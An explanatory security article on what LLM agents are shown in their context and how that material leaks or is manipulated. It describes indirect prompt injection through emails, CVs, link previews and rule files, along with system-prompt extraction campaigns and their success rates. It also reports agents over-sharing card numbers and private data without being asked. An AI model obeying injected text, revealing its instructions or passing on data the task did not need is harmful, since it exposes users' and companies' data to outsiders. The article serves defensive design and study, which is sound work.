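# What LLM Agents Are Shown When They Act: How It Leaks, How It Is Manipulated, and How to Limit It

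## What an agent is shown when it acts, and why that creates risk

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot open a file or send an email. An LLM agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software called a harness. The model outputs a request for an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Agents now write software, answer email and keep calendars for their users.

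At each step the model works from its training and its context window, which is all the text it can read. The user typed very little of that text. The rest is the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, documents, web pages, the results of earlier actions and sometimes passwords. This context creates two risks. One is disclosure, where material from the context reaches someone who is not entitled to it. The other is manipulation, where someone adds or alters material in the context to change what the agent does. An attacker will often manipulate an agent to make it disclose something, but either can happen alone.

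### One task, step by step

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, a study of how agents pass data from tool to tool, give a small everyday case. A user asks an agent to take the payment date from a transaction log and email it to an auditor. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs a task, and Anthropic reports that the field is converging on the same simple loop. On that pattern the auditor task would run as follows:

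1. The harness assembles the context. In Codex the system message, the tool definitions and the model's base instructions come first. Then come a message about file permissions, network access and when to ask for approval, any standing instructions from the developer or user, and a note on the working directory. The user's request comes last.

2. The model replies with a tool call: read the transaction log. The harness runs it.

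3. The harness adds the result to the end of the context and queries the model again. The file-reading tool has returned the full record, with the card number and security code as well as the date.

4. The model replies with a second tool call, this time an email to the auditor. The whole record is available to it as it writes the email.

5. The harness sends the email and adds the confirmation to the context. The model then writes a closing message to the user instead of another tool call, and the turn ends.

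Everything in the context normally stays there between steps. Bolin notes that each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous prompt, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation and keeps costs down. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, so a card number that enters the context early may still be there hundreds of calls later. When the text grows past a set threshold, the harness compacts the history into a shorter version, which may still contain sensitive details.

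### Seven kinds of material

| Material | What it is | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's request | The system prompt persists across tasks; the request lasts for one |
| Policy text | Rules that say what the agent may do, refuse or approve | Across tasks |
| Tool descriptions | The name, explanation and parameter list that tell the model what a tool does and how to call it | Across tasks, until someone changes the tool |
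| Retrieved data | Documents and records that the harness or the agent fetches because they seem relevant | One task |
| Tool outputs | Whatever a tool returns: a web page, a file, an error message | One task |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems | Until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps outside the context window and loads again later | Across tasks |

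The categories overlap a little. Retrieved data often arrives as the output of a search tool, and a file fetched that way can contain a password. Credentials don't have to enter the context at all. Codex, for example, sends its key for the model service in the header of a web request, outside the prompt. Credentials tend to enter the context by accident, when an agent opens a configuration file for some other reason.

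Who writes the material matters as much as how long it lasts. Developers usually write the system prompt and the policy text. Tool descriptions often come from whoever built the tool, especially when the agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server can change its list of tools during a session. Web pages and incoming emails can come from anyone. A doctored web page misleads an agent while it stays in the context, but a doctored tool description or memory appears again in the next task.

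### Why a label does not stop data from acting as an instruction

The harness marks where text came from. Every item in Codex's initial prompt has a role, and the roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for model behaviour, describes a similar ranking, in which each instruction has an authority level and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. The model learns this ranking in training, and unlike a computer's permission system, the labels alone do nothing to enforce it.

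The model processes the labels as text, like the rest of its input. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), which proposes a stricter tagging scheme, describes the usual design, in which all tokens (the word fragments a model processes) pass through the same attention mechanism, the calculation that relates tokens to one another. This mechanism has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Models learn the difference from position, formatting and statistical patterns in their training examples.

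In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article compares prompt injection with an older flaw that let attackers type database commands into an ordinary web form and have the site's database run them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values that fill it in, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. Many security specialists assume that a similar fix exists for language models. The article's author, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, thinks there may never be one, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no separate place to put data. The article advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with privileges that an outsider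 can trick it into misusing, and designing for the remaining risk.

That argument is based on how models work and doesn't show how often the confusion occurs. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for it in models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the activations, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested it on a short conversation about gardening. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's, so style affected the score more than the tags did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to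 70% where it found the most.

The same paper also tested ordinary injected commands hidden in a web page. All but one of the models obeyed them in 0–2% of runs, and the exception did so in 26%. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist these commands because they have memorised familiar attacks, and they cite work in which human testers who adapt their attempts succeed nearly every time. If they are right, designers can infer little about new attacks from a low failure rate on known ones.

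Labels are still useful. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice, but warns that they "do not create a hard security boundary". It lists typed regions of context and non-executable data blocks among the open research directions. The LLMON scheme attempts something like this by giving every instruction and piece of data an identifier and training the model to carry out only the instructions named in an explicit call. Better tags may well lower the failure rate, but the model still has to learn to follow them. David C's objection that such methods impose a distinction on a technology that does not make it therefore seems to apply here too.

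### The main terms, applied to the auditor task

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. Direct injection comes through the user's own channel, and indirect injection comes in content the agent reads. Suppose the company that runs the auditor's agent allows financial records to go only to approved addresses. A user attempts direct injection by wording a request to get around that rule. A supplier attempts indirect injection by hiding instructions in the description field of a transaction, expecting an agent to read the log one day. The supplier needs no access to the agent. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV that a recruiter's system will score.

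The term "prompt injection" is not used consistently. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reserves the term, which he coined, for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. When a user tricks a model directly, he calls it "jailbreaking". He makes this distinction because developers who think injection means coaxing an embarrassing answer out of a chatbot tend to ignore it as the model vendor's problem.

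Manipulation includes both forms of injection and other tampering with the context, such as an outsider's edit to a policy file. Disclosure concerns where material ends up. Manipulation can lead to disclosure, as when the supplier's hidden text causes the agent to send the log to the supplier. It can also do harm without leaking anything, for example by causing the agent to give the auditor a false payment date.

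People more easily confuse excess context with data over-exposure. Excess context is material the agent is shown that its task does not need. In the auditor task, the card number and security code are excess context as soon as the file-reading tool returns them, before any outsider has seen them. Data over-exposure begins when the agent puts them in the email. Lin and colleagues, who also give a formula for over-exposure, define it as data sent to a third party that the user did not mean to share and the task did not require. Data that moves only among components working on the user's behalf does not count. Broad consent in a provider's terms of service does not rule out over-exposure, because it does not establish what a particular request required.

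Trimming excess context removes much of what an agent could over-expose. Anthropic also recommends keeping the context small because models recall information less accurately as it grows. But trimming cannot remove sensitive information that the agent needs for its task. For example, an agent may need an account number to find the right transaction, even if an auditor should not receive that number.

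### Over-sharing with no attacker

In the auditor case, the tool returns too much and the model passes it on, without anyone attacking the agent. Lin and colleagues tested for this in five existing agents, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. They followed 2,337 paths from a tool that reads the user's data to a tool that sends data to an outsider, and found over-exposure on 759 of them (32.48%). In those runs, almost 80% of the transmitted fields were ones that the user had not meant to send and the task did not need. The 32.48% is not a rate for everyday use, because the researchers wrote their prompts to drive the agents down these paths. Some of the 759 are also probably false alarms, since the detector's precision in controlled tests was 92.48%.

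A model that recognises sensitive data must still judge who should receive it. A medical appointment may be fine to mention to a spouse but not to a manager. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested this judgement in 117 scenarios built from ordinary requests, such as sharing a calendar or summarising a list. Each scenario gave the agent some items that its message had to include and others that it had to leave out. Twelve of the fifteen agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%.

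Agents that were good at the task could still leak often. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required items in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included them in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. These leak rates are too high to apply to normal use, because Goel and Gurevych generated the scenarios with a search that favoured cases where stand-in agents leaked. They read the results as a ranking of agents, and newer models have since replaced several of those they tested. The gap between capable agents is the more useful finding, because it suggests that developers can reduce leaks without making agents less useful. Agents have also leaked information in real workplaces. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 investigation by the security company Glow, found that coding agents had put over 13,000 internal images from more than 300 organisations on public GitHub pages so that reviewers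 could see them.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison offers a test for whether an outsider could steal data through an agent, and it does not depend on how well the model resists injection. An agent is exposed if it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data out. Ways to send data out are easy to overlook, because a tool that loads an image from a web address or shows the user a link to click can leak data just as an email can.

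Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, which reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam email containing hidden instructions to gather private messages and forward them. If Email-Bot processes mail only from trusted senders, the instructions never enter its context. If it has no access to private data, the instructions enter but it has no private messages to gather. If it can send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, the messages don't reach the attacker. Any one of these restrictions stops the attack, even if the model doesn't detect it.

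Removing any of the three elements also makes an assistant less useful, as when it can no longer read email from strangers. Removal is difficult, too, because a single tool can supply all three. Willison cites GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish the contents through a pull request. Meta applies its rule to a session, meaning one context window, and says that an agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run without supervision. Starting a new session clears a malicious web page from the context window, but any note the agent saved to memory while reading the page remains.

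The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), a later issue of his newsletter, that it omits other, "even nastier" risks. An agent that can't access private data or send messages out can still follow an attacker's instructions to delete files. Meta's version covers some of these risks by widening the third property to include any ability to change state, such as making a payment or altering a record. Neither version addresses the auditor's email, where the agent leaks the card number without reading any hostile text. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve.

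## How to list what an agent is shown

To see what an agent is shown, a reviewer has to look at the requests that reach the model, because the developer's prompt file is only a small part of them. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with representative token counts. About 7,850 tokens load before the user's 45-token first message. The system prompt makes up 4,200 of those tokens, and the rest are standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, lists of tools and skills, and details of the user's machine.

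Once the agent starts work, most of what it adds to its context is tool results. In *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, Mason (2026) analysed 857 Claude Code sessions from one heavy user. Tool results made up 79.4% of the conversation by size, and the user's own text made up 7.9%.

### Capturing the requests

One captured request contains nearly everything the model could read at that moment. Because this material changes as the task proceeds, a reviewer should capture several requests from one real task. Useful ones are the first, one that follows a large tool result, the one that leads to an outgoing message or payment, and the first after compaction. Sub-agents, helper agents that take on part of the task, make their own requests, which the reviewer should capture separately.

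Some products can display the full request. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a debug view that shows the instructions, messages, tool definitions and tool results for each model call. VS Code's *Debug chat interactions* warns that logging is not retroactive, so the user must turn it on before the task begins. It also warns that the logs can contain source code and other sensitive data, so they need the same protection as the originals. If a product has no such view, a developer can route its requests through a proxy that records them, as Mason did for some sessions.

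Ordinary monitoring logs are not a reliable record of what the model received. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring data, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes tool definitions an opt-in field, so a log can follow the standard and still omit them. A log of tool outputs may also contain text the model never received. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes harnesses that cut long outputs before passing them on. In one production trace, the cut removed all 128 records of the fault the agent was looking for.

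Even a captured request can fail to show everything the model receives. Bolin notes that OpenAI's server, not Codex, supplies the system message, and that Codex's newer compaction method returns an encrypted item that only the server can read. A reviewer should list such items and mark their contents "unknown".

### Describing each item

The next step is to split the request into items, with a new item wherever the author changes. A ledger record may contain a free-text field that suppliers fill in, and that field needs its own row. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, follow the same rule in a permission system they designed, because a tool that a company trusts can still return text that someone else wrote. The reviewer then answers six questions about each item:

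1. Where did it come from? The answer should name the file, tool or harness component that put it there, since any fix will start at that point.

2. Who could have written it? The role label doesn't settle this. Codex gives the "user" role to a description of the working directory and to standing instructions from several files, as well as to what the user typed. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a permission scheme for coding agents, treats everything the agent loads from the project folder as untrusted, including instruction files and comments in code.

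3. How sensitive is it? This depends on what the wrong person could do with it. A password that opens the whole ledger is worse than one line from the ledger.

4. Does the task need it? One test is to remove the item and run the task again. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, did this with an agent that itemises hotel expenses in Microsoft's accounting software. When they kept only the last five tool exchanges, the share of fully itemised expenses rose from 71% to 79%. Adding a short summary of older exchanges raised it to 91.6%, so the agent did need something from the material they had removed.

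5. How long does it stay? The number of later model calls is more informative than "one task", which can mean three calls or three hundred.

6. Which exit routes are open while it is there? These include emails, web requests, links shown to the user and any field in a form that an outsider will read. The model's provider also receives every request, along with any reseller or logging service in between.

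### An invoice assistant

Suppose a company uses an assistant that reads supplier invoices from email, checks them against a ledger and drafts payments for a clerk to approve. It has already processed several invoices, and the harness has compacted the history once. The clerk asks for the next invoice, and the assistant is about to draft the payment.

| Item and source | Tokens (illustrative) | Who could have written it | Sensitivity | Needed? | How long it stays |
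|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with payment rules | 3,000 | The assistant's developer | Medium | Yes | Every session |
| Definitions of 6 email, ledger and payment tools | 6,000 | The company's programmers | Low | Yes | Every session |
| Definitions of 14 chat and calendar tools | 14,000 | An outside vendor | Low | No | Every session |
| Date and clerk's details, from the harness | 300 | The harness's developer | Low | Yes | Whole session |
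| Notes from earlier sessions, from a memory file | 700 | The agent, drawing on emails it had read | Medium | No | Every session |
| Clerk's request | 50 | The clerk | Low | Yes | Until compaction |
| Summary of this morning's earlier invoices | 1,500 | The model, drawing on emails and ledger records | High | No | Partly beyond the next compaction |
| Current invoice, from the mail tool | 2,450 | Anyone who can email the company | Medium | Yes | Until compaction |
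| This supplier's record, from a ledger search | 800 | Accounts staff | High | Yes | Until compaction |
| Other suppliers' records, from the same search | 2,200 | Accounts staff | High | No | Until compaction |
| Error message from the ledger, with a database password | 1,000 | The ledger software | High | No | Until compaction or longer |
| Total | 32,000 | | | | |

All items in one request share the same exit routes, so the table has no column for them. Here the assistant can send email, show links to the clerk, and write the payment reference, which the supplier will see.

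The counts are based on published figures. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives about 55,000 tokens for 58 tools from five common services, or a little under 1,000 per tool. Lodha and colleagues report 500 to 3,000 tokens per tool response. System prompts vary widely in length. *Arbiter* (2026) measured those of three coding agents at 22,000 to 78,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 to 19,000 tokens. The longest, Claude Code's, was several times Anthropic's representative figure, so a reviewer should measure the prompt in use instead of relying on published sizes.

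The task does not need 19,400 of the 32,000 tokens (61%), most of which are for the chat and calendar tools. By default, Claude Code loads only the names of MCP tools until it needs the full definitions. If the invoice assistant left out the 14 definitions it does not need, the unneeded share would fall to 30%. In 99 requests that Mason captured in full, unused tool definitions took up 20.2% of the bytes, and old tool results that the agent never referred to again took up 26.5%.

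Suppliers and other people who email the company can influence 4,650 tokens, or about 15%. Nearly half of those are in the notes and the summary, which a reviewer might assume are safe because the model wrote them. Counting the tool vendor as an outsider raises the share to 58%. Whether to count the vendor depends on how much the company trusts it and whether it can change the tool definitions without notice.

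### Text that the user never sees

Users can't reconstruct this table from what they see on screen. When Claude Code reads a file, the user sees a one-line notice while the model receives the whole text. A hook, a script that runs automatically after certain actions, can add text without any notice. In Anthropic's example, a formatting hook adds 120 tokens after one edit and 100 after another. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes harnesses that add reminders, the current plan and a running summary to the base prompt, depending on which features are on.

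Some of this hidden text comes from third parties. Many assistants fetch a preview of any link in a conversation, even if the user did not ask them to open it. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) points out that the page's title and description then enter the context alongside the user's instructions. If a supplier's email contains a link, the reviewer should check whether the harness adds a preview and, if it does, list the preview in a separate row.

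Error messages are also easy to miss, because a reviewer who traces a successful run may look only at the calls that worked. They can stay in requests longer than other tool results. Mason built a tool that removes old results but keeps error messages, because the model needs them for debugging. In the invoice example, a similar tool would remove the old ledger records but keep the error message containing the password.

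### Old results in the history

Mason also measured how long tool results stay. For each result, he multiplied its size by the number of later turns in which it remained in the context. He then added these products and divided by the total size of the results:

A = Σ (size × turns survived) / Σ size

The median for main sessions was 84.4, so in a typical session an average byte of tool output stayed in context for about 84 further turns. The median for sub-agents, which run for less time, was 12.8. These figures come from one user who regularly filled the context window, and they will be lower for short tasks. Still, a reviewer can't judge a tool result only at the step that produced it, because it can stay in context for many turns afterward.

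### What compaction carries over

How much detail survives compaction depends partly on the instructions for writing the summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces a compaction prompt that includes instructions to preserve identifiers, web addresses and host names exactly, which helps the agent resume its work but would probably also preserve account numbers. The prompt also includes an instruction to merge earlier summaries into the new one, so a detail can last through several compactions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also re-reads up to five recently modified files after compacting and restores the contents of any that are no longer than 5,000 tokens.

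The summary also obscures who wrote what. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. A supplier's words can therefore reappear labelled as the user's. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of coding agents, adds that a summary restates earlier material in another voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be.

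Fei and colleagues tested how this affects payments, using permission systems that work out which actions the latest user message allows. In one test, the user had stated which account should receive the rent, and a notice from an attacker gave a different account as plain data. The user then asked the agent to pay the rent. When the system worked from the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. It never allowed that payment when it worked from the user's own words. The models that wrote the summaries usually flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged injected data.

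Better summaries can't fully solve this problem. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts an account number from a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Then:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much genuine and forged text differ, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). An attacker who copies the format and typical values of real records can reduce it to 0, and the system then accepts forgeries as often as genuine records.

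Their fix is to give the permission system the user's messages unchanged and authenticated, while the agent still reads the summary. With this fix, no attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked runs. But it protects only details the user has stated. If a clerk says "pay this invoice", the account number comes from the document, so the company needs some way to authenticate the document's source.

In the inventory, everyone whose text went into a summary counts as one of its authors. A reviewer can identify them by comparing the last request before compaction with the first one after it.

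### What sub-agents receive

In Anthropic's example, a sub-agent starts with a short system prompt, its own copy of the project instructions, a set of tools and skills, and a 120-token task that the main agent wrote. It doesn't receive the earlier conversation or the main session's notes. It then reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 tokens to the main agent. A reviewer who captures only the main agent's requests will see those 420 tokens but not the files. Such a capture could miss much of an agent's activity, since 567 of Mason's 857 sessions belonged to sub-agents.

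Each kind of sub-agent therefore needs its own table. Its exit routes matter too, because a sub-agent in Claude Code gets most of the main agent's tools. The text a sub-agent returns becomes a row in the main table, and its possible authors include whoever wrote the files the sub-agent read.

### Ranking the rows

The first rows to deal with are those for sensitive items that appear in the same request as text written by outsiders, while the assistant has a way to send data out. These are the conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta, applied to individual items. Without outsider text in the context, the assistant may still leak the data by mistake, but an outsider can't cause the leak at will.

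Lan and colleagues tested this combination with a small open model that had secrets in its context and automatically previewed web pages. Hostile text in the previews made it send the secrets out in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on its final answers missed 95% of those leaks. The setup was deliberately simple, so the rate is weak evidence about stronger models. Limiting which domains the agent could contact worked much better than defences in the prompt.

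In the invoice example, every sensitive row is in the same request as a supplier's email. The error message ranks first because it contains a password that could open the whole ledger and that the task doesn't need. The other suppliers' records and the summary come next, since the company can remove them without affecting the payment. The current supplier's record is as sensitive as the other suppliers' records, but the assistant needs it to check the invoice, so the company has to restrict the exit routes instead. The notes and the invoice email follow, which could lead to a wrong payment even if nothing leaks. The chat and calendar definitions take up 44% of the tokens but rank low for disclosure because they contain nothing secret.

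A reviewer should also compare rows across all the captured requests, because a password that enters at one step and a hostile email that arrives twenty steps later will appear together if the harness keeps the password that long.

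## System prompts and policy text

The company in the invoice example could remove the chat tools and the other suppliers' records, but it has to keep the system prompt, which holds the payment rules and goes into every request. It can only control what the prompt says. It is safest to assume that outsiders will eventually read the prompt, so the company should include only what it could accept seeing published. Rules need more thought than the rest of the prompt because a model can break a rule even when the prompt includes it.

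### What a reader gains from each part

A system prompt usually covers the assistant's role, the product, the tools, the rules for using them and the requests to refuse. Much of this is harmless, but *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists four kinds of content that can help an attacker: sensitive details of the system, internal rules, filtering criteria, and roles and permissions. The table applies these to the invoice assistant and adds a fifth, product know-how.

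| Part of the prompt | Invented example | What a reader gains | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product know-how | How to match an invoice to a misspelt supplier name | A method to copy | Keep it if the company can accept copying |
| Tool wiring | Tool names and the type of database behind the ledger | A list of targets, and a hint about which attacks suit them | Keep what the model needs to pick a tool; leave out the database |
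| Approval thresholds | Payments under $1,000 need no second approval | The amount to stay under | Enforce it in code |
| Exceptions to rules | Skip the ledger check for urgent rent invoices | A story to tell | Remove it, or have code check the condition |
| Refusal rules | Refuse questions about other suppliers | An idea of which wordings the rule misses | Keep it, but block access to the data as well |
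| Roles and permissions | Administrators can change bank details | Which account to steal or imitate | Leave it to the login system |

Revealing a threshold in a system prompt does little harm if something outside the model enforces it. OWASP gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the bank's payment system enforces that limit, someone who reads the prompt learns little more than the bank might print in its terms, but if only the chatbot enforces it, they learn which rule to attack. Exceptions are more useful to an attacker because each one describes a condition that someone can pretend to meet. Passwords and keys should never be in the prompt.

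### How easily prompts leak

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports an audit called NEVAN, which covered far more models than earlier tests of its kind. It tested the 363 text models listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model received the same short system prompt, with a random 16-character code (the "flag") and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent then wrote to each model as an ordinary user and tried to obtain the flag, changing its approach when an attempt failed. A researcher steered the agent, especially on the hardest models. The test software hid the flag from the agent and counted a success only when the exact characters appeared in a reply.

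The agent obtained the flag from 296 of the 363 models (82%). Another 17 were unavailable or couldn't hold a text conversation. Excluding them, the rate is 86%. The agent failed with the other 50, which included the newest models in the catalogue from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Late in the campaign, it held about 2,700 conversations with the hardest models and obtained the flag from only one more. Newer models therefore seem to resist better, although untried approaches might still succeed.

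A capture shows that a model prioritized a user's request over its system prompt at least once. The researchers didn't repeat their attempts, so they can't tell how often this would happen. A capture also doesn't show that the model would reveal a card number or a medical record, because such data may trigger caution that a meaningless string doesn't. It doesn't show how other models would behave, even those from the same company, and the test included no tools, documents or memory. But a single success matters to a company that relies on secrecy, because one user can post the prompt for everyone. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public GitHub collections that already contain the prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products.

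NEVAN measured the leak of one exact string. A company may care more about the meaning of its rules, which a model can give away in its own words. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tested for this with an automated agent, JustAsk, and report that it recovered the system prompts of all 41 commercial models they tried. For most of these models they had no original prompt to compare with, so they used a consistency score. It averages the agreement between repeated attempts by one method and the agreement between different methods. They counted a score of 0.7 or more as a success.

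Agreement between a model's repeated answers is weaker evidence than a match with the true prompt. A model might give the same description every time because it learned it in training, even if it has no hidden prompt. A stable answer can also be false: eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were verbatim, and 68% contained little more than a basic identity and generic guidelines.

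The method did well where Zheng and colleagues had the true text. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, the recovered text scored 0.89 against the prompt that xAI had published for its chatbot Grok and 0.87 against the one in Google's open-source coding agent, Gemini CLI. In controlled tests, the consistency score also correlated closely with true similarity (0.94). JustAsk can therefore fairly clearly recover real prompts, but it is less clear that it did so for all 41 models.

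Telling a model to keep its prompt secret helped only a little when Zheng and colleagues tested four models with known prompts. With no protection, the recovered text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the true prompt. A plain "do not reveal" instruction reduced that by 6.0%, to 0.676, though the similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. Instructions that described known kinds of attack reduced the average to 0.587, which is 18.4% lower than with no protection. These percentages measure the drop in similarity, not the share of the prompt that stayed secret. Even a partial leak may be enough for an attacker who needs only one detail, such as an approval threshold.

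### Watching for extraction attempts

A company can also monitor what users send. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a filter called AdvGuard that sits in front of the model and reads only the incoming messages. A small classifier first scores each message for signs of an extraction attempt and blocks the obvious ones. AdvGuard then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier message in the session, if the two are similar enough. Linked messages form groups, and the score of a group C is the sum of the similarities w on its links:

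s_C = Σ w

Ordinary conversation tends to produce small, loose groups of messages, while repeatedly rewording the same request produces a large, tight group that a statistical outlier test detects. Innocent work such as editing an essay can also produce many similar messages, so a second classifier examines the pattern of links within the group before AdvGuard acts. If that classifier finds an attack, AdvGuard refuses further messages in the session.

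Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on streams in which about one message in ten was an attack. It caught 91–100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. In longer conversations, the first classifier alone caught 69% of attacks, while the full system, which also uses the links between messages, caught all of them. They also placed AdvGuard between two automated attacks and four models. Exact recovery of the prompt fell from 73–95% to 0–1%, and recovery of the full prompt inside a longer text fell from 74–98% to 1–9%. The filter added an average delay of 33 milliseconds.

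These results probably overstate how well the filter would work in practice. The four models were small and old (one was GPT-2), and every message was in English. AdvGuard doesn't check documents or tool outputs for hostile text, and the tests excluded attackers who work through several accounts. Attacks on a real service are also likely to be much rarer than one message in ten. If a service received 10,000 ordinary messages and ten attacks, a filter with a false alarm rate of 3.4% would wrongly flag 340 messages and correctly flag at most ten. The rate was below 1% in most of the tests, but even that could mean dozens of false alarms. A filter like this can slow down a persistent attacker, but a company that uses one should still write its prompt as if it will leak.

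### Keeping prompts secret or publishing them

One reason to keep a prompt secret is commercial, since a competitor can copy in a minute what took a long time to refine. Another is security. Nayan and colleagues argue that a leaked prompt can reveal how an application works and help an attacker plan the next step, and Zheng and colleagues describe prompt extraction as reconnaissance for a larger attack. Even imperfect secrecy has some value if it slows that reconnaissance.

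OWASP agrees that a leaked prompt can help an attacker, but says a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. The mistake behind a leaked password was storing it in the prompt, and if a leaked list of roles lets someone gain extra access, the mistake was leaving authorisation to the model. OWASP also points out that people can work out many of a product's rules by using it and watching how it responds.

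Some companies publish their prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* covers the Claude website and mobile apps, but not the API. Willison (2024) welcomed the first release partly because the prompts can serve as documentation that providers never thought to write. Published prompts can be incomplete. The first release left out the instructions for Artifacts, a feature that opens a separate window for running code. VentureBeat reported that researchers noticed the omission and Anthropic then promised to add them.

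xAI started publishing after someone tampered with a prompt. On 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of Grok's account on X without permission, and the chatbot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, it said the public would be able to review every change. It was not the first such incident, as The Decoder (2025) noted: xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's behaviour that February.

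Secrecy did not prevent this change, and it may have made the cause harder for outsiders to find. Publishing a prompt helps only if the published text is the one in use, so a company should also have software compare the live prompt with the approved version. Few outsiders would review an invoice assistant's prompt, so there is less reason to publish it than a public chatbot's prompt. Writing it as though it were public still takes little effort and removes most of the harm a leak could do.

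### Instruction files that other people can write

Coding agents also take instructions from files in the project they are working on, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Anyone who can change such a file can instruct the agent. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular GitHub projects and found these files in 26.3%. The median length of a project's instructions was 818 words, and 82% of the projects with such files had edited them since creating them. A third showed signs of coming at least partly from a generator, an AI agent, a software tool or another project. In 44 projects, the development server of Next.js, a web framework, had inserted its own block of instructions.

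Agents treat these files differently. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code gives CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message after the system prompt, with no guarantee that the model will follow it. Codex's prompt, reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), ranks direct instructions above AGENTS.md. It also ranks files in subfolders above those higher in the folder tree, so someone who can write only to a subfolder may still override the project's main rules in that subfolder.

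Instructions can also disappear without notice. If a developer adds a private file named CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, Claude Code by default stops reading AGENTS.md, including any security rules in it.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, describes two protections. Gemini CLI loads project files only if the user trusts the folder. Hermes scans each file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any. OpenCode and Mistral Vibe load some instruction files only when the agent opens something in the same part of the project, so a reviewer who captures only the first request would miss those files.

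It isn't clear how much damage a hostile file does. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested three combinations of agent and model on 36 programming tasks, with and without planted files that discouraged defensive checks. The hostile files changed the share of secure results by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two results was secure, and in half of those it was the one produced with the hostile file. Each task was run only once per condition, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that tampered rule files could steer many coding agents, and that existing detectors either missed most of these files or raised many false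 alarms.

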